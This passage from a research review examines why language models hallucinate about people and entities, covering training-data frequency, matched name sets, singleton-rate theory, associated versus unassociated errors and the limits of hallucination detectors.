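String counts are the easiest to obtain, but they can be badly wrong. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) annotated English Wikipedia with the entities it mentions. "Buffalo" counts towards the football team in one sentence and the city of Buffalo, New York, in another, and phrases like "the team" count too. They compared these annotations with ordinary text searches for 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether each passage concerned the entity. The annotations found more correct passages for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on which search method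 they were compared with. When many passages were retrieved per entity, at least 97% of those from the annotations were correct, compared with 84% for an exact search for the main name and 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included nicknames. Jung and Gonen identified the "rare" concepts in PhantomBench by string search, so some of them may be common things under another name.

### How to build a frequency-matched set

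A frequency-matched set contains names that are equally common as strings but differ in what the model has learned about them. Researchers can build one only for a model whose training text they can search. This is possible for Pythia, OLMo and the small models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on their annotated Wikipedia, but not for Claude, Gemma or most of the other models in the studies above.

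The first step is to count how often each name occurs. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) did this to find people who had left few traces in a large corpus. The researchers extracted up to 10,000 personal names from a set of documents and kept those that occurred fewer than 51 times but in at least three documents. They then counted all the names in a single pass through the corpus. This kind of search also matches parts of other words, such as "Ann" in "Annex", so they read samples of the text around the rarer matches. After they removed names with only trivial appearances by hand, 156 were left, which suggests that a carefully checked set is likely to be small.

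The names then need to match in length and spelling. Matching token counts helps, because token count alone partly separated some of Brzezinka's groups, but two four-token names can still be spelled very differently. A stricter test is to train a classifier on spelling alone and replace names until it can no longer separate known from unknown names in a fresh sample, with an AUROC near 0.5.

Both groups also need the same kinds of entity and the same questions. When Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 for everything it knew about 100 people, it returned an empty list for 32 of them. In each of the nine other categories they tried, such as events and plants, it did so for at most 16 in 100. A set with more people among its unknown names would therefore show a difference unrelated to frequency. The choice of question matters because texts mention an album's artist more often than its record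 label, as Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KGHaluBench*.

#### Checking what the model knows

The last step, checking what the model knows, is the hardest. Open questions like Li and Shi's are a good test of whether the model recognizes a person, especially since they included each person's role, employer and field to distinguish people who share a name. But a matched set also requires testing whether the model knows the specific fact.

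Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They distinguished between encoding a fact, meaning that the model has stored it, and knowing it, meaning that the model can produce it when asked:

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

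Here $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers when the model answers question $q$ eight times, excluding answers the grader could not mark as right or wrong. The two tasks in $\mathcal{E}_f$ give the model the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, and the model needs to succeed on only one. The four questions in $Q_f$ don't include this text. Two ask for the fact in the original direction (which club hosted Oasis's first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?), and the model has to pass all four.

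By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them unless they reasoned before answering. A matched set based on one direct question would put many of those facts in the "unknown" group, although the model had stored them. Three groups would be better: facts the model knows, facts it has stored but cannot recall, and facts it appears not to have stored.

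The encoding test has its own weakness, because a hundred words of an article may let a model guess the answer as well as remember it. Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts, but some of the facts they counted as "encoded" could still be good guesses.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher finds an "unfamiliar" feature that is active on 10% of famous names, 70% of obscure real names and 90% of invented ones.

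Everyone in both groups is real, so non-existence cannot explain the 60-point gap between famous and obscure names. The gap could come from the model's ignorance of the obscure people, from their lack of fame or from the spelling of their names. Testing a second set of obscure people, with the same counts and similar spelling but for whom the model knows the answer, would show whether knowledge matters. If the feature is active on about 10% of them, it tracks knowledge, but if it is active on about 70%, it tracks rarity and the model's knowledge makes no difference. A result of 40% would suggest that each contributes about half.

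The gap of 20 points between obscure and invented names looks like an effect of non-existence, but it may just reflect a mixture of known and unknown people in the obscure group. Suppose the model knows a share $q$ of the obscure people as well as it knows the famous ones, and the rest no better than the invented ones. Then

$$0.1q + 0.9(1 - q) = 0.7$$

which gives $q = 0.25$. If the model knows a quarter of the obscure people, the gap needs no further explanation.

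A test of this would use real people whose names never occur in the training text and are spelled like the invented ones. A rate near 90% would support the mixture explanation. Since the model cannot tell that these people exist, a rate near 70% would probably mean that the invented names still differ from the real ones in some way the matching missed.

The groups must also be large enough to estimate the gap precisely. With 42 names in each, as in Brzezinka's lists, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap is about 3 to 37 points. With 400 in each, it is about 15 to 25.

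### Does exposure predict accuracy?

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer factual questions more accurately when their training data contains more relevant documents. The same year, Mallen and colleagues, who created PopQA, found that models answer more reliably from memory about popular entities, and that giving models documents to consult helps most with obscure facts. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) points out that these findings explain which facts a model is likely to store or recall, but not why it sometimes picks the wrong entity when it has all the facts it needs. The paper argues that how strongly a clue is linked to one entity compared with competing entities matters more than rarity.

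Mallen and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which depend on what people read and not on what a model has seen. Gottesman and colleagues compared page views with actual exposure by counting the passages that mention a question's subject, its answer, or both. The number that mention both tracked their largest model's accuracy on PopQA most closely, ahead of page views. The same was true of models trained on much broader text than Wikipedia. Gottesman and colleagues' models answered only 7.4% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. How often a fact appears is a better guide to accuracy than fame, and studies that sort names by fame are probably using fame partly as a stand-in for fact frequency.

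Increasing model size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved accuracy on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but barely changed it on rarer facts. Calderon and colleagues studied much larger models and found that the strongest ones were only a few percentage points more likely to encode popular facts than obscure ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. Greater size and more training data may eventually let models encode rare facts without making them as easy to recall as popular ones.

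If so, "the model never learned this" is a poor description of many mistakes about obscure things. A familiarity signal might then reflect how easily the model can recall a fact, and rephrasing the question could change the signal.

#### Popularity when the model chooses what to say

Giordano and Razniewski grouped 600 Wikipedia subjects by how many statements Wikidata has about them and asked three models to list facts about each subject. The table shows precision, the share of a model's statements that the reference texts support, and recall, the share of the reference facts that the model produced.

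| | Fewer than 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4, recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Only DeepSeek shows the pattern expected from the earlier studies. GPT-5.4 listed more of the known facts about popular subjects, but the references supported a smaller share of what it wrote about them. This may reflect gaps in the references rather than more mistakes. The references for each subject were its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages, which leave out a lot about a popular subject, and a true statement missing from them counts as unsupported. In the main experiment, which covered 20 models, the references contradicted only 7% of statements and neither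 supported nor contradicted another 44%.

Llama 4 Scout's results hardly changed with popularity. It also made statements about 91 of the 100 non-existent things, compared with 43 for DeepSeek and 22 for GPT-5.4. Perhaps familiarity has little influence on whether Llama answers, although its recall is so low at every level of popularity that any difference would be hard to see.

Robertson and colleagues built a more elaborate measure from seven statistics about each entity, including page views, links and article length, and adjusted for the type of entity and the facts requested. The resulting estimate of difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.40 with the models' scores on questions set aside for testing. Popularity clearly matters, but even with these adjustments it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

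#### Two results that go the other way

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no relation between how common a medical concept was and how often models hallucinated when it was the right answer. The models had to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical concepts. The correlation was −0.039, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. However, the researchers counted concepts in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not in the models' training text. The relevant frequency is how often the training text pairs a concept with its code. That could be low even for common conditions, because a doctor may write "hypertension" every day without ever writing its code.

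*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether models simply favour famous names. Each question had two candidate scientists, one right and one wrong, and the wrong one was more famous in 61% of cases. Every model setting hallucinated less often in those cases, the opposite of what such a preference would produce. One GPT setting, for example, was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. Error rates were also lower when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1%. A likely reason is that models have learned more facts about famous scientists, which helps rule them out when they are the wrong answer.

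### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, to make errors about rare facts. They expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text.

This sounds as though the model will be wrong about the birthdays it saw once, but the argument depends on birthdays it never saw. Suppose the training text states a birthday ten times: Einstein's seven times, and those of three other people once each. The singleton rate is the share of examples whose question appears only once:

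$$\text{sr} = \frac{|S|}{N} = \frac{3}{10}$$

According to an estimate by Alan Turing, this is also roughly the probability that the next birthday to come up will not have appeared before. The model could memorise all ten statements and still have no information about these new cases.

A model that doesn't know someone's birthday could abstain, but its training discourages that. A base model learns to match its training text, so if people in that text usually state birthdays rather than say they don't know them, the model will usually state one too. A date chosen at random is wrong 364 times out of 365.

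#### From guessing to a proof

To prove this, Kalai and colleagues relate generating answers to a simpler task, classifying statements as valid or false. Any model can do this task after a fashion: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They show that the rate of errors in what a model generates is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, when half of the test statements are valid and half are false. No classifier can reliably sort statements about birthdays it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. The result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

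$$\text{error rate} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{W} - r(N) - \delta$$

$W$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. If this number varies between questions, $W$ is the smallest one. $N$ is the number of training examples, and $r(N) = (35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ is a correction for limited data. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model and the training text each give to the responses that the model rates above the threshold.

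The correction for $N$ is large unless there is a lot of data. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million. The familiar rule that the error rate is at least the singleton rate is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

#### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. That is reasonable for birthdays but less so for many facts in hallucination studies. A person's name often hints at their birthplace, for example, so a model may do better than chance on somebody it has never read about. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that there is only one way to write each answer. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these two assumptions fail. Finally, the proof assumes that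 questions come up as often in testing as they did in training. A researcher who deliberately asks about obscure people breaks this assumption and should see a higher error rate.

The assumption about calibration limits the result most. A model that declines whenever it lacks the answer makes no errors of this kind, but it no longer matches its training text, so $\delta$ is large and the formula guarantees nothing. Gemma-4-12B's frequent refusals therefore don't contradict the result. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after further training largely because of how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

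Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), and their results fit the theory. In their simulations, hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen once. When they gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which made the model less calibrated, hallucination fell by half in some cases.

An earlier version of the argument, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), shows that how much a calibrated model must hallucinate depends on the kind of fact. Texts such as the notes of public meetings contain many unremarkable details that appear nowhere else, so a calibrated model would have to invent a lot of them. Titles of academic articles, by contrast, tend to recur in other articles' references, so the statistics don't force a model to make them up. The theory therefore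 doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with a well-known paper by other people.

Kalai and colleagues treat an invented person and a real person whose birthday never appears in the training text as equivalent. Their theory supports using invented names to study missing facts, but it does not predict the internal signals that either kind of name produces.

### Setting exposure by training on made-up people

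Researchers can avoid much of the matching by inventing people and then training a model on them. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li generated short biographies of 100,000 people with random birth dates, universities, employers and other attributes, using about 50 templates for each kind of sentence. They knew exactly how often each person appeared in the training data. Most of the attributes were independent of one another, so the model could not predict one from the others.

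Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used a version of this design to track what a 44-million-parameter model learned during training. They tested it on sentence templates it had not seen for the person in question, so it could not succeed by memorizing whole sentences. For comparison, they calculated the best score a model could get using only how common each birthplace or employer was overall, with no information about any individual.

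The model soon matched the ideal model with no knowledge of individuals, then stopped improving for a while. This pause lasted longer when there were more people. During it, the model developed the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the answer, and it began to learn about individuals only afterwards. At that point, its predictions about people it had never seen became worse than the ideal model's, because it had started giving them specific wrong attributes with too much confidence. Presumably, once a model has learned that a name determines the answer, it applies this to new names too.

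This is the clearest evidence that exposure matters apart from spelling and existence. All the people are invented, and the names in the model's training data are no more natural than the others. The model was still less confident about people who were not in its training data, although it was more confident than it should have been. A difference in exposure is therefore enough to produce a difference in confidence. The experiment does not show how much exposure contributes in a large model, where spelling and fame also vary, and the small model was not trained to abstain.

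Zucchet and colleagues also varied how often each person appeared. They gave the person ranked $i$ a probability proportional to

$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{i^{\alpha}}$$

Everyone appears equally often when $\alpha$ is 0, but at 0.7 the first person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. Values between 0.6 and 0.8 shortened the pause most, because the model could develop its recall mechanism on the frequent people and then use it for the others. The same design could show how a familiarity signal changes as the number of biographies per person rises from one to ten or a hundred, with all the names made the same way.

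Training an existing model on facts about half the names on an invented list would create a matched set with fewer resources, but it could damage the model's stored information and so distort a comparison between taught and untaught names. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their model on new people after its original training, it lost much of its information about the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies helped only partly.

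### Matched names in natural text

The *LMEnt* models fall between models trained on made-up biographies and commercial models. Their training data is real text about real people, and Gottesman and colleagues can trace which passages were used at each stage. The collection has 12 models, the largest with 1 billion parameters, and includes copies of each saved at regular intervals during training.

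How often a fact appeared in training did not fully determine whether these models got it right. Between one saved copy and the next, the largest model learned about 8% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together only 1 to 10 times in that interval, and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared together more than 1,000 times. The way the text refers to an entity may be part of the reason. Among frequent facts, those the model got right had more often appeared in passages that used proper names for both subject and answer, rather than phrases like "the 47th president". Among the rarest facts, this made no difference.

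These results suggest a way to find matched names. The model correctly answers questions about some facts with only a few mentions but not about others with equally few, so a researcher could pair facts from the two groups whose names are similar in length, spelling and type. Some of the correct answers will be lucky guesses, especially for questions with few plausible answers, such as a person's religion. Using questions with many possible answers would reduce that problem.

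Nobody seems to have published a circuit study that compares known and unknown names matched in all these ways, so the share of a familiarity signal that comes from word frequency and spelling is still unmeasured. Ou and colleagues (2025) identified knowledge circuits using synthetic data, where exposure is easier to control, but a study of hallucination would also need to compare known names with equally common unknown ones. Galeone and colleagues report that a single attention head in layer 9 separates obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, and conclude that the signal tracks how well the model knows an entity. Without matched names, however, a head that responds to rare spelling or to fame could score equally well.

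The *LMEnt* models could provide a first estimate. A researcher could find a familiarity direction by comparing popular with obscure names, then check how much of the difference remains between known and unknown names that appear equally often in the training text. These models have not been trained as assistants, so the experiment would cover recall and wrong answers but not refusals. To test refusals, a researcher would first have to train one of them as an assistant, keeping the annotated text as a record of its original training data.

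## Why do models make errors about names they recognise?

Invented names can be used to test what a model does when it has no information about someone. Studying why a model gets facts wrong about a name it recognises requires entities the model partly knows, which an invented person cannot be. Few experiments include such entities. Ferrando and colleagues, for instance, discarded every entity for which Gemma got exactly one attribute right.

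### A familiar researcher and the wrong paper

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy is not one of its authors, but the guess is plausible because he works on deep learning and the paper is one of the field's best known. The researchers don't find the choice of paper surprising, since a model that has committed to an answer should give its best guess. They wanted to know why it answered at all, when it declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study.

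In the Batson prompt, two features for unknown names help activate the "can't answer" features, and none of the "known answer" features from the Michael Jordan prompt is active. When the researchers turned on those "known answer" features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features weakened and the model hallucinated. The effect grew as they increased the activity of the "known answer" features.

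Karpathy's name might switch off the default refusal even though the model doesn't know the answer. The results for the Karpathy prompt fit this explanation. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features found for Jordan are also active in it, though more weakly, and they inhibit the features that promote refusal. When the researchers substantially suppressed these "known answer" and "known entity" features, the refusal features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

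This experiment turns a real mistake into a refusal by suppressing features that were naturally active, but it covers only one prompt and needed a large change. A useful comparison would be a question about Karpathy that the model can answer, such as what field he works in. If suppressing the same features also made the model refuse that question, the features would indicate only that the model recognises him, and "known answer" would be a misleading label.

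The weaker activity for Karpathy could mean that the model has a graded signal of how much information it holds about a person, but that the threshold for answering is set too low. Or the features may be less active simply because Karpathy is less famous than Jordan. In that case, no threshold would separate the questions about him that the model can answer from those it can't.

It is also unclear whether the model had never stored the title of a paper by Karpathy or had stored one and failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models fail to recall many facts they have stored. Asking the model who wrote one of his real papers would help to settle this.

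### Errors that draw on the name

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted thousands of wrong answers by how much the model had relied on the name to produce them. In their introductory examples, a model might say that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, because it has no information about her, and that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama was born in Honolulu, but texts often mention him together with Chicago, so the wrong answer comes from a real association.

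They add that the same association can produce a true statement, and give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as the example. This example is false, which suggests that such mistakes are easy for people to miss too. Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago.

The experiment used 12,293 questions about people in Wikidata, each asking for a father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The researchers chose these relations because each has a single answer that is hard to guess from the wording. They tested the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and found similar patterns in both. The figures below are for Llama.

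For each wrong answer, they ran the prompt again while blocking attention to the name, then measured how far the prediction moved using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$P$ is the model's prediction with the name visible and $Q$ its prediction with the name blocked. The divergence between them is zero if blocking the name makes no difference. An error counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one if it was below. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

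These labels are only approximate. Many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so some "unassociated" errors probably draw on the name too. A high divergence shows only that the name affected the prediction. A Polish-sounding name might lead the model to predict a Polish name for the father even if its training data never mentioned the person.

#### How the two kinds of error arise

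The researchers disrupted the model layer by layer at three points: the vectors at the name, the attention from the end of the prompt to the name, and the vectors at the end of the prompt. Disruption affected associated errors in the same places as correct answers, and affected unassociated errors much less. The researchers acknowledge that the attention result follows from how the errors were labelled, but they treat the other two results as independent support. However, information at the name can reach the end of the prompt only through attention, so if blocking that attention barely changes an answer, disrupting the name probably won't change it much either.

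Other measurements depend less directly on the labels. The vectors at the name were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in layers 10 to 15. The researchers also compared the vectors at the end of the prompt within each group, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. It was about 0.9 for every group in the early layers. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Apparently, information about a particular person makes the vectors point in more different directions, and without it they stay close to a direction shared by all prompts with the same wording.

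Llama also spread its probability over fewer possible answers when it was correct or made an associated error than when it made an unassociated error. On all these measures, associated errors resemble successful recall.

#### Errors about popular and obscure people

Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table shows Llama's answers for the least and most popular groups.

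| | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors make up about 1% of errors in the least popular group of people and 29% in the most popular group. An experiment on obscure people will therefore contain hardly any associated errors. But even in the most popular group, unassociated errors are more than twice as common as associated ones. A model can recognise a celebrity and still have no basis for naming the celebrity's mother, because most texts about a famous person don't name her.

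#### What detectors miss

Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error. They used 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers for training and 200 of each for testing. The table shows the average AUROC over five random splits.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the end of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
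| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every method detects unassociated errors well and associated ones poorly. Checking whether five sampled answers agree gave the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. Page views alone (last row of the table) detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, with no access to the model, so the probes may be measuring little more than fame.

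A good overall score can hide this weakness because unassociated errors are much more common. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on the other kind would have an AUROC of about 0.89 on all of Llama's errors. Most people would call that a good hallucination detector, but it would be of little use for many of the errors about well-known people.

The researchers also trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. That was about the same as the 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had originally answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones.

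### Famous athletes and invented titles

Bielik's answers about famous athletes show how often a model can recognise a name but describe the person incorrectly. The table shows how well Brzezinka's probes separated the 42 famous athletes from invented ones, and how many of the 42 each model described correctly in all five attempts.

| | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, famous against invented (AUROC) | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
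| Fully correct, strict marking | 0 | 2 | 10 | 19 |
| Fully correct, lenient marking | 6 | 16 | 24 | 33 |

The strict counts are probably too low, because the marking also failed answers that hit the 64-token limit and treated unreadable verdicts as wrong. But both counts rise steeply with model size, while the probes are near perfect at every size. The two Gemma-4 models show a similar gap. Under strict marking, they fully described only 3 and 7 of the same athletes, although probes separated famous from obscure names with an average AUROC of 0.94 in both.

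Brzezinka then tested, for the famous athletes only, whether a model's activations before it answered could predict which ones it would get wrong. He used three pass marks, counting an athlete as correct if at least three, at least four or all five answers passed the lenient marking. Of the 12 combinations of model and pass mark, eight had at least eight athletes in both the correct and incorrect groups. The table shows four of these, one per model.

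| Model and pass mark | Wrong / right | Dispersion | Probe | Probe, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, three of five | 23 / 19 | 0.698 | 0.584 | 0.677 |
| 4.5B, five of five | 26 / 16 | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.675 |
| 7B, five of five | 18 / 24 | 0.748 | 0.706 | 0.819 |
| 11B, five of five | 9 / 33 | 0.681 | 0.929 | 0.744 |

In two of the four cases, the probe did worse than a probe trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label scores come from a single shuffle, so another shuffle could easily score higher. The score of 0.929 in the largest model might be a real signal, but only nine athletes were in the "wrong" group. The best dispersion scores for the 4.5B and 11B models came from layers 0 and 1, too early for the model to have retrieved much, which suggests that these scores are noise.

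The test was also hard because the question "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" lets the model choose which achievements to mention. It may invent a championship in one sample and leave it out of the next, and no signal read before the model writes its first word could fully predict that. A question about one particular championship would be a fairer test.

Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, seems to predict wrong answers better, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models, but these figures partly reflect how familiar the athletes are to the models, because they include the obscure and invented ones.

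### Missing facts and failed selection

The idea that factual errors have more than one internal source predates these studies. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, started from an account of recall in which early MLPs gather facts about a name and later attention heads select the one that answers the question. They expected a model to make mistakes if either step failed.

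Researchers gave Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J about 80,000 fill-in questions, such as "The capital city of France is". For each wrong answer, they took the output of every MLP at the last token of the name and converted it directly into scores for words. If the right answer was in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved it but failed to select it. They called this an extraction hallucination. Otherwise they called the mistake an enrichment hallucination, meaning that the early layers had not supplied the fact.

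| | Llama 2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors from missing facts (enrichment) | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors from failed selection (extraction) | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Taken at face value, Llama 2 had the right answer available in more than three quarters of its mistakes. The threshold is generous, however. Llama 2 has 32 layers, and a word chosen at random would have about a 27% chance of reaching the top 1% in at least one of them if the layers were independent:

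$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 0.275$$

The layers aren't independent, which lowers the figure, but common answers such as "France" or "English" may rank high for many names. Some errors in the "failed selection" row probably belong in the row above.

In a second experiment, the researchers looked for the source of errors without using the threshold. They added random noise to the name's input vectors and kept the cases in which the noise made the model prefer the right answer. They then swapped individual outputs between the noisy and original runs to see which ones affected the answer. These were mostly outputs of early MLPs at the name for enrichment errors, and of late attention layers at the end of the prompt for extraction errors. This is good evidence that the two groups of errors differ inside the model, even if the line between them is rough.

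Extraction errors also involved stronger associations. The researchers measured association by the inner product of the input vectors for the name and the answer:

| Average association with the name | Right answer | Model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment errors | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Extraction errors | 1.17 | 1.69 |

In both enrichment and extraction errors, the model gave the answer with the stronger link to the name, but in extraction errors the right answer also had a fairly strong link. Random disturbances corrected extraction errors more often, switching the model to the right answer 55% of the time, compared with 14% for enrichment errors. Yu and colleagues write that models were less certain when making enrichment errors, but the average uncertainty they report was slightly higher for extraction errors (an entropy of 4.76 against 4.54).

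It is tempting to treat extraction errors as the same thing as Cheang and colleagues' associated errors, but the two studies ask different questions. Yu and colleagues ask whether the right answer was available, and Cheang and colleagues ask whether the wrong answer depended on the name. The two distinctions can be combined:

| | The model has the right answer | The model lacks the right answer |
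|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer draws on the name | Obama's birthplace given as Chicago | a famous deep-learning paper for Karpathy, if the model knows none of his |
| The wrong answer does not | the model fails to recall a stored fact and guesses | Brenda Johnston's birthplace given as Portland |

Invented names can produce only the errors in the right-hand column, mostly the bottom one. They are least able to represent the Obama case, because two things the model has learned about him compete.

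### When a stronger association wins

Competition is easiest to see when a model can state the relevant facts separately. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in July 2026, describes 2,925 questions that each name two similar scientists. Each question gives a short description that fits both scientists and a final fact that rules one out. The researchers also asked about that fact separately for each scientist, to check whether the model could state it.

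| | Wrong on all questions | Wrong when both facts were right | Errors with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

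Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer errors than any of these, but its results are harder to compare because the questions came from an earlier step that used Gemini. Every model made many errors on questions for which it had given both facts correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but luck probably explains no more than half of the errors in four of the six rows.

The models could also make the comparison when they didn't have to rely on memory. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the error rate was zero in six of the eight settings and at most 3.4% in the others. The difficulty is therefore in using a remembered fact when the rest of the description suggests someone else.

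The researchers suggest that links between particular scientists and particular awards, institutions or fields mislead the models. A simple preference for familiar names does not explain the errors, since models made fewer of them when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. However, the researchers tested only the models' answers and could not inspect the models' internals or count anything in their training text.

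#### Single phrases can tip the choice

*When the Wrong Key Wins*, from September 2026, looks for these links in smaller open models. In its opening example, the model must pick which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called All-Stars. The All-Stars clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway, possibly because it links the record label more strongly with him than with Stewart.

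The researchers neutralised one phrase at a time in the scientist questions by replacing its input vectors with an average vector. Single phrases strongly affected which candidate the model preferred, but about as much when the model was right (0.500 on average) as when it was wrong (0.453). A strong association is therefore not in itself a sign of error. Pairs of phrases pulled in opposite directions more often in wrong answers (19.3%) than in correct ones (13.7%).

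To test whether exposure creates such links, the researchers wrote facts about 50 pairs of fictional people and trained the last four layers of three existing models on them. The people in each pair shared some facts, but the text repeated one shared fact more often for one person than for the other. As the imbalance grew, the models showed a stronger preference for the person who appeared more often with that fact. The measure of preference rose from 0.028 with no imbalance to 0.232 with the greatest imbalance in Qwen2.5, from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama 3.2 and from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral 3. Frequency can evidently cause this bias, although its strength varies a lot between models.

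This competition is also hard to detect with ordinary detectors. On questions for which Llama 3.1 8B knew both facts, detectors that used its hidden states had AUROCs of 0.573 to 0.730, close to what Cheang and colleagues found for associated errors. A detector that removed an influential phrase from the prompt and measured how the model's preference changed reached 0.910. Errors may therefore show more in how the answer responds to a change in the prompt than in any single state of the model.

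#### How a common pattern hides an exception

In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) followed such competition through training. They built sequences from random tokens so that the models' existing knowledge would not interfere. Each sequence had four background tokens, one distinguishing token and an answer. Within a group, 5, 25 or 100 distinguishing tokens led to the same answer, and one led to a different answer. A comparable error would be calling a physicist a chemist at an institute where the other 100 scientists are chemists.

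They measured this error relative to how reliably the model gave the common answer when it was right:

$$\text{RO} = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{exception})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{ordinary case})}$$

In Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this rate often rose to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. Early on, the ordinary cases account for most of the model's total error, so training mainly improves those. Once the model has learned them, the exceptions make up more of the remaining error, and training begins to correct them. Larger models learned both the common pattern and the exceptions sooner. With more data there were more exceptions to learn, and recovery took longer.

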